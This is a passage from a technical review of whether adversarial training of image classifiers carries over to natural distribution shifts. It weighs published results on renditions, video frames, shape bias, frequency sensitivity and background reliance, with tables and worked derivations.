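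For this comparison, Taori and colleagues fitted the trend to accuracy on the anchor frames, so ρ measures only how well a network keeps its accuracy between an anchor and its worst neighbour. Adversarially trained networks had an average ρ of +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust, far more than on ImageNetV2. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average τ of −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which means they misclassified the worst neighbour of about 94 more anchors out of 1,109 than ResNet-50s with standard training. On YTBB-Robust their average τ was −0.7, a very small difference of about 14 anchors out of 2,030.

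The average ρ for the ResNet-50s alone is lower, at +4.3 and +3.9. The three larger networks that Xie and colleagues trained can't easily explain the difference on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, since they would have to lie about 15 points above the trend. The two averages may cover different sets of models. The ResNet-50 figures are better for comparison with τ.

Shankar and colleagues had earlier tested one of the larger networks, the adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 with denoising blocks. The table compares its accuracy with that of three other networks, including VGG-11, an older standard network with similar accuracy on the anchors.

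| Network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchors | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame | YTBB-Robust, anchors | YTBB-Robust, worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 | 54.3% | 40.8% | 53.6% | 43.2% |
| Standard VGG-11 | 57.3% | 41.3% | 54.7% | 38.4% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 91.4% | 82.0% |

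On YTBB-Robust, the adversarially trained network is a point behind VGG-11 in anchor accuracy but nearly five points ahead in worst-frame accuracy. It is more consistent across frames, but its worst-frame accuracy only matches that of a standard ResNet-50, a smaller model. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, it is still almost 12 points behind the ResNet-50 and about 16 behind standard ResNeXt-101s. Shankar and colleagues call the robustness gain modest, about 3% compared with models of similar anchor accuracy. Training on video frames, which also teaches the network the new classes, raises worst-frame accuracy far more on both datasets.

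Robustness to attacks also predicts consistency across video frames better than it predicts robustness to other natural shifts. In Taori and colleagues' testbed, ρ under attack correlates with ρ on the worst frames at 0.84 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.70 for YTBB-Robust. The correlations with ρ on the anchor frames are 0.30 and 0.35.

High correlations have misled researchers on video before. In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) found that networks' consistency across video frames correlated with their accuracy on colour-altered images, with r near 0.95. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5 after controlling for ordinary accuracy. They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered colour saturation. It lost 1% of its accuracy when the saturation changed, against 12% for a baseline model, but it lost 18% on the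 video frames, against 19% for the baseline. The evidence for adversarial training is stronger than a correlation, because the adversarially trained networks themselves are above the trend.

Some adversarially trained models also beat the trend on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames. An l2-trained and an l∞-trained ResNet-50 both have a ρ of +6.4, and one of the smoothed networks has +5.0. These gains are less convincing because the trend fits this set poorly and a ResNet-50 trained on greyscale pictures does slightly better, with a ρ of +6.9. Most of the adversarially trained networks still have a negative τ, whereas a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images has a τ of +6.3.

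### Renditions and sketches

The best case for adversarial training is ImageNet-R, where one of Xie and colleagues' networks, with denoising blocks and PGD training, has a ρ of +22.7 and a τ of +5.7. Both are above zero, as Taori and colleagues require of a useful method. Only models trained on much more data reach a higher ρ, up to +29.1, and some of those trained on Instagram pictures, which may well have included renditions.

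Xie and colleagues' three networks all cluster well above the trend on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. But the two results are not independent, because Hendrycks and colleagues included the ImageNet-Sketch drawings in ImageNet-R, except for mirrored duplicates and a few faulty images. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 drawings per class, so it could supply up to a third of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes.

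Hendrycks and colleagues tested a different adversarially trained network, the ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues trained at an l∞ budget of 4/255. It did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50. The table shows accuracy, converted from their error rates, and its middle column is for ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
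| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50, stylised images | 91.1% | 41.5% | 49.6 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 |

Adversarial training gives the smallest drop in the table and the lowest accuracy on renditions. The drop is smaller than its lower starting accuracy alone would explain. If the trend on ImageNet-R has a slope of 1 on logit axes and passes through the ordinary ResNet-50, it would predict about 13% accuracy on renditions for a network that gets 74.9% on ordinary photographs. The adversarially trained network scores 31.4%, so its ρ would be roughly +19, close to the +22.7 for Xie and colleagues' network. A steeper line would make ρ larger.

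The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. In both, adversarially trained models are much more accurate on renditions than their clean accuracy predicts. Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50 loses so much accuracy on ordinary photographs that this gain doesn't make up for the loss, but Xie and colleagues' larger network has a net gain on renditions.

### Denoising blocks and data augmentation

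Denoising blocks could be responsible for part of the gain on ImageNet-R, since τ compares Xie and colleagues' best network with a model that has neither the blocks nor adversarial training. One of the three networks in the cluster is a partial control, the ResNet-152 that Xie and colleagues trained adversarially without the blocks. Taori and colleagues describe all three as feature denoising models, but their model list labels this one as the baseline. Although they give no separate ImageNet-R score for it, its position in the cluster suggests that the blocks are not the main cause.

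Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50 has no denoising blocks either, and by the rough estimate above it is about 19 points over the trend on ImageNet-R. Adversarial training alone can therefore put a network well above the trend, though denoising blocks may add something.

Data augmentation improves accuracy on renditions at a much lower cost. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix, which mixes several simple alterations of each training photograph, gives a ρ of +10.2 for a ResNet-50 and +11.2 for a ResNeXt-101. That is about half the ρ of Xie and colleagues' network. But the ResNet-50's τ is +10.7 by Hendrycks and colleagues' figures, nearly twice as large, and it keeps practically all its clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues' two networks with denoising blocks have 11 and 13 points less clean accuracy than the standard networks of the same size. Someone who wanted a classifier for both photographs and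 drawings would do better with the augmentation. (The highest ImageNet-R accuracy without extra data, 57.8%, belongs to an AdvProp network, which trains on both clean and adversarial images.)

Robustness to attacks is one way to do well on renditions, but many of the models with high scores on renditions have little of it. Across all the non-standard models, the correlation between ρ under attack and ρ on ImageNet-R is only 0.30.

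### Shape and texture

A cartoon lighthouse has the outline of a lighthouse but no brickwork. If standard networks identify objects mainly by texture, they should do badly on such pictures, and a network that relies more on outlines should do better.

The evidence that standard networks prefer texture comes from cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made them with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface style of another. Given a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard ResNet-50 assigns "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no cat is among its top three guesses. The same architecture can learn to rely on shape, as it did when they trained it on a version of ImageNet whose textures they had replaced with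 style transfer.

The full test set has 1,280 such images in 16 broad classes, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes. They combine 160 images that supply shapes with 48 that supply textures. If a network gives the shape's label for n_s images and the texture's label for n_t images, its shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Answers that match neither label don't count. A network that gives the shape's label 200 times and the texture's label 600 times has a shape bias of 25%.

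Several studies report that adversarial training raises shape bias. Using visualisations and measurements, Zhang and Zhu (2019) found in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* that adversarially trained networks capture shapes and other long-range patterns better than normally trained ones and depend less on texture. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested five ResNet-50s with different strengths of adversarial training and reported a "perfect relationship" between that strength and shape bias. These networks had a stronger shape bias than nearly all the others among the study's 52 models, although none matched people.

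The networks did not become more like people in other ways. The stronger the adversarial training, the more accuracy they lost on images with random degradations, and rotating the images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. A higher shape bias therefore does not guarantee broader robustness, even on tests where people do well.

### Objections to the shape explanation

Cue-conflict images may not separate shape from texture cleanly. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), the texture in an image often keeps the colours and parts of the outline of the object it came from, which makes that object easier for a network to identify. The test also allows only shape or texture as answers, although colour is a separate cue. The paper criticises the comparison with people because they answered by picking icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

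Under this formula, shape bias can also rise without a network recognising any more shapes. Suppose the network with 200 shape answers and 600 texture answers loses most of its ability to recognise textures, so that the counts become 200 and 200. Its shape bias doubles to 50%. Since adversarial training makes networks less accurate overall, some of the reported rise in shape bias could come about in this way.

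*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that the hidden units of robust networks are neither strongly shape-biased nor strongly texture-biased, and mostly detect simple, low-level features. This makes it less likely that adversarial training produces detectors for whole shapes. It could instead remove the network's most fragile texture features, so that the network classifies images using what remains, including edges and outlines.

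The change is also smaller than the 2021 results suggest. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares an adversarially trained network with networks whose training images imitate how human sight matures. The adversarially trained network had a lower shape bias than those networks, well below the human range. Like the ordinary baseline, it also grouped images mainly by the scene around the object, so adversarial training had left at least one shortcut in place.

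More shape bias doesn't reliably improve performance either. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports that ImageNet accuracy falls steadily as shape bias rises across models. Among adversarially trained networks, generalisation improves with shape bias up to a point and then declines, and the turning point seems to depend on the attack budget. The paper notes that it has not shown that shape bias causes these changes, and that some of the patterns could be spurious because the best models in the comparison are all adversarially trained.

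These objections weaken the claim that adversarial training teaches networks to recognize shapes. They do less to weaken the narrower claim that it makes them rely less on fine texture, which is enough to explain the gain on renditions.

### What the explanation predicts for ordinary photographs

If adversarially trained networks gain on ImageNet-R because they rely less on texture, they should not gain similarly on ImageNetV2. A new photograph of a tabby cat shows the same fur as the training photographs, so texture still helps identify the right label. A network that relies less on texture loses useful evidence with no compensating benefit, so it should be less accurate on both the original ImageNet photographs and the new ones, as happens when an adversarially trained network falls on the trend.

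A network that relies on outlines should have no advantage on ObjectNet, and might do worse. ObjectNet's photographs show household objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, such as a wicker chair lying on its side, and this changes their outlines more than their textures. Adversarially trained networks do tend to score slightly below the ObjectNet trend, and Geirhos and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy when they rotated images, which fits the same explanation. The ObjectNet evidence is weak, because the deficit is small and depends on the choice of baseline.

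Other methods that disturb texture, such as DeepAugment, show the same split. A ResNet-50 trained on both stylised and ordinary images has a ρ of only +0.55 on ImageNetV2, which falls to −0.04 after further training on ordinary images alone. But training on stylised images raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by more than five points in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests.

The prediction depends on how much networks use texture when it agrees with shape, and cue-conflict images can't measure that. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that these images show which cue determines a network's answer when the two disagree. A network that answers "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin may still have information about the cat's shape in its inner layers, and may use it on ordinary photographs, where the two cues agree. Adversarial training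 could therefore greatly change the results of the conflict test with little effect on the recognition of ordinary cats.

Hendrycks and colleagues' other new datasets provide a further check, because they do not change texture in the way that renditions do. One consists of shopfronts from Google StreetView. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shopfronts has an error rate of 27.2% on new ones from the same countries and 56.7% on French ones. Training on stylised images raised the French error rate to 59.3%, and AugMix lowered it only to 55.4%. On a set of fashion photographs with changes in viewpoint, zoom and the visible part of the garment, none of the methods did much better than their ordinary accuracy would suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that there is more to robustness than texture bias. They did not try adversarial training on either dataset, but the texture explanation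 gives no reason to expect it to do better than the augmentations.

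## Why does robustness to small pixel changes not carry over?

Adversarial training constrains a network's predictions only within a very small distance of each training photograph. A new photograph lies far outside that distance, so nothing guarantees a benefit under natural shift. But noisy and blurred images also lie outside it, and adversarially trained networks do better on those than ordinary networks do, so distance doesn't explain the whole pattern of results. Researchers have looked for the rest of the explanation in the features these networks use. There is good evidence that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to changes in fine detail. The evidence that it makes them rely more on backgrounds is weaker, because most tests don't separate that reliance from lower accuracy.

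### How far outside the ball a new photograph lies

Changing all 150,528 colour values of a photograph by the same amount a, on a scale from 0 to 1, shifts it by an l2 distance of a√150,528, or about 388a. The table uses this to compare the usual attack budgets with some other changes.

| Change to the photograph | l2 distance |
|---|---|
| Usual l2 budget | 3 |
| Every colour value changes by 4/255, the usual l∞ budget | 6.1 |
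| Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 | about 31 |
| Every colour value rises by 0.1, so the picture is slightly brighter | 39 |
| Values differ by 0.2 on average (root mean square), as they might in a second photograph of the same object | 78 |

The last row is an invented figure, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the two photographs differed by only 10 of the 255 brightness steps on average, their l2 distance would be 15, five times the budget.

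An lp robustness guarantee covers only perturbations inside the lp ball, and nobody can specify a better set of perturbations for natural shifts. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between lp distances and natural changes may be why lp-robust networks do poorly on some natural benchmarks.

However, a large pixel change doesn't by itself make a network fail. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) report in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that an ordinary ResNet-50 with 76.2% clean accuracy still gets 69.8% on artificially brightened ImageNet photographs. But adding a single faint wave pattern with an L2 length of 15.7 can bring an ordinary network's accuracy below 30%. The direction of a change matters as well as its size, so a network trained against small changes might still learn something useful about larger ones.

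### From adversarial perturbations to random noise

Random noise is the clearest case in which it does. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images come from the same fault. They start with a linear classifier, which divides the space of images with a flat boundary. Let d be the l2 distance from a photograph to that boundary, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the answer. That part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are, and the classifier makes an error when it exceeds d. If this happens with probability μ, then

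$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Ford and colleagues give an example with noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1% on noisy copies of an image. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away. A 1% error rate on these noisy copies therefore implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer to the image than they are.

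By the same formula, if adversarial training moved the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.5 away, the classifier could tolerate noise with σ = 0.215 at the same 1% error rate. A typical noisy copy would then be 11.9 away, so a gain of 0.27 in the worst direction would give a gain of more than 6 in a typical direction.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on real networks. For each test image, they estimated the noise level at which the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, and they used PGD to find the nearest error. For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images lay close to the formula's predicted line. The researchers had an adversarially trained network only for CIFAR-10, because no robust ImageNet model was public then. That network departed furthest from the line, with its nearest errors further away than the formula predicts. It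 also tolerated more noise than the ordinary network.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for any classifier, supports this. If a classifier mislabels a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies of an image, then at least half of those copies lie within a distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. So a defence can't move errors far from noisy images without also reducing the number of errors among them.

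Adversarial robustness does not always carry over even to noise. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network scored 78.2% on images with Gaussian noise, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. On pepper noise the scores were 27.5% and 81.4%. Such a network can resist small l∞ changes by rounding each pixel to black or white, which does not make it stable in general. Training on noise can also give narrow robustness. An ImageNet network that Ford and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise scored 57% on very noisy images. The public version of the same test stores the noisy images as JPEG files, a change people can hardly see, and on it the network scored 10%.

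The argument also depends on the noise having no preferred direction. Noise of length 31 moves an ImageNet-sized photograph only about 0.08 in any one direction chosen beforehand. A change in lighting, viewpoint or background is concentrated in particular directions, some of which may affect the classifier's output. If a boundary is 3 away, a change of length 39 crosses it when just 8% of that length points towards it. The theory therefore supports a gain on noise but gives no reason to expect one on new photographs.

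### Fine detail and broad patterns

Adversarial training also helps with several kinds of blur, but it appears to hurt performance on fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues attribute this difference to the frequencies that each corruption affects. An image can be described as a sum of waves, where low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry broad areas of light and colour, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Noise adds relatively more energy to the high frequencies, many blurs remove high-frequency energy, and fog and contrast changes act mainly on the low frequencies.

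To see which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues drew Fourier heat maps, as follows:

1. Take a wave pattern U with a single frequency, indexed by i and j, and scale it to an l2 length of 1.
2. Add it to or subtract it from every test image at a fixed strength v, treating the three colour channels independently. The altered image is X + r·v·U, where r is +1 or −1 at random.
3. Measure the network's error rate on the altered images and colour the point (i, j) on the map accordingly.
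4. Repeat for every frequency, with the lowest at the centre of the map and the highest at the edges.

On CIFAR-10, with v = 4 and 1,000 test images, the ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more stable at high frequencies and somewhat less stable at the very lowest. A network trained on Gaussian noise had a similar map. Yin and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training bias a network towards low-frequency information.

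The table gives Yin and colleagues' accuracy figures for CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with artificial corruptions at five severities. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of ordinary image transformations. They removed its brightness and contrast changes because CIFAR-10-C includes them.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise in training | AutoAugment |
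|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 79.1% | 88.4% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 89.8% | 70.7% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 82.6% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 92.4% | 96.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
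| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training raises average accuracy by nearly four points but does worse than ordinary training on another common score, mean corruption error. This score divides a network's error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's and averages the ratios, so lower is better. Adversarial training gets 108, against 100 for the ordinary network and 64 for AutoAugment. It does worse because the ratios give more weight to errors on easy corruptions, where the ordinary network's error rate is low. On brightness, for example, the error rate rises from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.6, although the adversarially trained network's error rate is nearly as high on clean images.

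The gains on noise, blur and pixelation are solid, since the adversarially trained network is more accurate than the ordinary one on these corruptions despite being less accurate on clean images. They also extend to images outside the l∞ ball used in training. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, every point in that ball is within an l2 distance of 1.74 of the original image, whereas Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 moves an image about 5.5.

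The losses on fog and contrast need more care. At the highest severity, Ford and colleagues report the following figures:

| CIFAR-10-C, highest severity | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 85.7% | 55.3% | 30.4 |
| Fog | 76.6% | 44.2% | 32.4 |

At the lowest severity the losses are about 8 points, no more than the difference in clean accuracy. The larger losses at high severity are partly expected, because a less accurate network loses more points under most harsh shifts. Ford and colleagues' ordinary network has about 95% clean accuracy. If both networks lost the same amount on the logit scale, so that the trend had a slope of 1, the adversarially trained network would score 68% on severe contrast changes and 54% on severe fog. It actually scores 13 and 10 points lower than that, and its lower clean accuracy accounts for the rest of the loss.

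Even that shortfall depends on the choice of ordinary network. Yin and colleagues' ordinary network has 96.3% clean accuracy and scores 74.3% on severe fog. Using it in the same calculation gives a predicted accuracy of 43% for the adversarially trained network, close to its actual score. The average loss on contrast also shrinks, from 15 points with Ford and colleagues' figures to 5 with Yin and colleagues' figures, because the two ordinary networks differ by ten points on that corruption.

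A similar problem affects another experiment, in which Yin and colleagues added noise only at the lowest frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two, but on clean images it already makes less than a third as many errors as the adversarially trained network. The tests therefore give clear evidence that adversarial training helps at high frequencies, but less clear evidence that it is especially harmful at low ones.

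Frequency doesn't fully predict robustness either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. Its heat map showed more stability at low frequencies, but its accuracy on severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect this is because natural images hold most of their information in low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones.

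Their experiments with filtered images show that a network loses useful information when it ignores fine detail, though coarse structure evidently helps to classify photographs too. They trained and tested ImageNet networks on images from which they had removed most of the low frequencies, leaving patterns almost invisible to people. Accuracy was still above 50%. When they instead removed most of the high frequencies, leaving what looked like simple blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%.

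Fine detail may therefore explain the ImageNetV2 results in the same way as texture. The new photographs are as sharp as the originals, so ignoring fine detail lowers accuracy on both test sets. However, the heat maps for adversarial training come from CIFAR-10, and Yin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments include no adversarially trained network. The maps may look different on ImageNet, because Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on its dataset, architecture and training method.

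### How adversarial training can favour spurious features

Changes in noise, blur or fog leave the background where it was. Many natural shifts don't, and here adversarial training could do active harm. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, make this argument with a linear model. It predicts a number Y from a list of features X, using weights θ:

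$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\mathrm{opt}}\rangle + W$$

The brackets mean "multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results". X is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and W is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ_w². Some features, called core features, determine Y. The rest are spurious, meaning that they correlate with the core features but have zero weight in θ^opt. With unlimited data, ordinary training would find θ^opt, so the resulting model would not use the spurious features.

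An attacker may now add any δ with an lp norm of at most ε to X, in order to make the squared error as large as possible. Write r for the error without an attack, Y − ⟨X, θ⟩. The attack changes it to r − ⟨δ, θ⟩, so the attacker's best move is to make ⟨δ, θ⟩ as large as possible and to give it the sign that makes the error worse. Hölder's inequality gives the largest possible value, which the attacker can always reach:

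$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(r-\langle\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|r|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The q-norm is the dual of the attack's norm. It measures how far an attack with a budget of 1 can shift the output of a model with weights θ. If the weights are 3 and 4, an l∞ attacker can change both features by the full budget and shift the output by 3 + 4 = 7. An l2 attacker has to divide the budget between the features and can shift the output by at most √(9 + 16) = 5. An l1 attacker does best by using the whole budget on the feature with the larger weight, which shifts the output by 4.

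The training loss is the average of this squared error. Expanding the square gives

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[r^2]+2\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\,\mathbb{E}|r|+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

Because X and W are Gaussian, r is Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance

$$\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})^T\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})+\sigma_w^2$$

The average absolute value of such a variable is c₁σ_θ, where c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Substituting this and collecting terms, with c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36, gives Moayeri and colleagues' result:

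$$L(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

The loss depends on the ordinary prediction error σ_θ, which is smallest at θ^opt, and on the dual norm of the weights, which training can lower by moving away from θ^opt. A larger ε makes the norm matter more.

A small example shows when using a spurious feature helps. Suppose a model has one core feature and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Without an attack, the best weights are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. If σ_w is 0.1 and ε is 0.5, changing the weights to 0.5 each raises the prediction error σ_θ from 0.10 to 0.24 but may lower the dual norm.

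| Attack | Dual norm, core feature only | Dual norm, even split | Loss, core feature only | Loss, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| l2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| l∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| l∞, spurious feature three times larger | 1 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

When a model uses both features, an l1 or l2 attacker must divide the budget between them, and this benefit outweighs the worse predictions. An l∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so splitting the weight only makes the predictions worse. In the last row, the spurious feature's values are three times as large, so a weight of about 0.17 has the same effect as 0.5 did before. The attacker's limited change to that feature then matters less, and using the feature helps again.

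If the correlation between the features disappears at test time, the model that uses only the core feature still has a squared error of 0.01 without an attack, but the error of the even split rises from 0.06 to 0.51. Adversarial training has made the model more robust to the attack but much less robust to the shift.

Moayeri and colleagues ran larger simulations of the same kind, with two core and three spurious features. Under l1 and l2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with ε. Under l∞ attacks, this happened only after they scaled up the spurious features. They then disturbed the correlations with random noise, which always harmed models that could use all features more than models restricted to the core ones.

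The l∞ result fits Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem, in which adversarial training taught the model to ignore tiny features. A background, by contrast, stays informative under attack, because a change of 4/255 per colour value is too small to replace it.

### Background tests on twenty ResNets

To find out whether this happens in real networks, Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet models from Salman and colleagues. The set has one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five l2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five l∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

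ImageNet-9 groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a new background, taken either from another image of the same class or from a random image. The difference in accuracy between these two versions is the background gap. Nine of the ten models adversarially trained with l2 perturbations had a larger gap than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten l∞ models did. The relative drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds was 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained at an l2 budget of 5 and 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

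The Waterbirds dataset consists of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new last layer on this task. All ten l2 adversarially trained models and six of the ten l∞ models had a larger drop in accuracy from matching to mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary network did. On both datasets, this gap mostly grew with ε.

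Two other tests add noise to one part of a photograph and measure how much accuracy falls. RIVAL10 has ten broad classes and outlines of the objects, so the noise can go on the object or on the background. A network that relies on the object should lose more accuracy when the noise is on the object. Salient ImageNet-1M uses the original 1,000 classes and marks regions that contain core features. On both datasets, stronger l2 training made networks less sensitive to noise on the object or core region, relative to noise elsewhere. Stronger l∞ training had this effect on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet-1M. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that spurious features have a smaller scale in Salient ImageNet-1M, because with 1,000 classes a smaller change to the background is enough to make it indicate the wrong class.

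The difference between the two norms is the best support for the theory, since the derivation predicts it and a general loss of quality wouldn't obviously produce it. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the l2 and l∞ models have similar clean accuracies at matching positions in their series (62.8% and 63.9% for ResNet-50s at the fourth budget). But the theory can account for l∞ training whether or not it raises spurious reliance, by taking the spurious features to be large if it does and small if it doesn't. Moayeri and colleagues did not measure the scale of any background directly. In some Wide ResNet-50s they later tested, l∞ training even seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which they say their theory doesn't explain. They suggest that low accuracy, which leaves less room for a drop, may contribute to the smaller gaps.

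Comparisons with ordinary networks are less convincing because accuracy is again a confounder. If the ordinary ResNet-50 scores 85% with same-class backgrounds, a relative drop of 9.7% takes it to 76.8%, a fall of 0.54 on the logit scale. The same logit fall would be a relative drop of about 15% for a network that starts at 75%, and about 18% for one that starts at 70%. These starting accuracies are hypothetical, but they show that lower accuracy alone could explain much of the increase from 9.7% to 18.9%. A fairer test would compare adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks that are equally accurate on same-class backgrounds.

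### Does the ObjectNet result show extra harm?

ObjectNet is the only natural shift in Moayeri and colleagues' comparison that changes the whole test set, so it is their most direct evidence about new photographs. To account for the lower clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks, Moayeri and colleagues divide each model's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio is still lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, which they attribute to greater reliance on spurious features.

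The ratio is not a fair control if accuracies follow a line on the logit scale, as Taori and colleagues found for standard models on ObjectNet. Take the simplest case, a trend with a slope of 1. Write o for a model's odds of being right on clean images, which is its accuracy divided by its error rate. The shift multiplies these odds by some constant k below 1. Clean accuracy is o/(1+o) and shifted accuracy is ko/(1+ko), so their ratio is

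$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}_2}{\mathrm{acc}_1}=\frac{k(1+o)}{1+ko}$$

This ratio rises with o, from k for a very inaccurate model to 1 for a perfect one, so a less accurate model has a lower ratio even if it lies exactly on the trend. A slope above 1 makes the effect stronger.

The slope for ObjectNet is indeed above 1, at 1.31 in the line calculated earlier from Liu and colleagues' standard models. The predictions below apply that line to the clean accuracies of the ordinary ResNet-50 and some of the l2-trained ones, assuming zero effective robustness.

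| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Trend predicts on ObjectNet | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 15.5% | 0.20 |
| l2 budget 0.25 | 74.1% | 14.1% | 0.19 |
| l2 budget 1 | 70.4% | 11.4% | 0.16 |
| l2 budget 3 | 62.8% | 7.6% | 0.12 |
| l2 budget 5 | 56.1% | 5.4% | 0.10 |

The ratio halves between the first row and the last with no extra loss of robustness. Moayeri and colleagues scored predictions on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. A different scoring method would change the levels but not the direction of the effect. We should therefore expect their finding from models on the trend, and Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained networks lie roughly on that trend.

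A result below the trend also wouldn't show that backgrounds are the cause. Moayeri and colleagues treat ObjectNet as a shift that affects only spurious features, but its unusual viewing angles also change the objects' outlines. A network could therefore fail on ObjectNet because it recognises the objects themselves less well, as the shape explanation would predict.

Their comparison with ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the corruption benchmark, has the same flaw in reverse. The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy is roughly constant across models, which they interpret as no extra loss. On a logit trend, this ratio should fall for less accurate models, so a constant ratio would put adversarially trained networks above the trend. For example, Yin and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.2% on clean images and 50.9% on average under corruption, a ratio of 0.67. For a network with 62.8%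 clean accuracy, a line through that point with slope 1 on the logit scale predicts 35% under corruption, while a constant ratio would give 42%.

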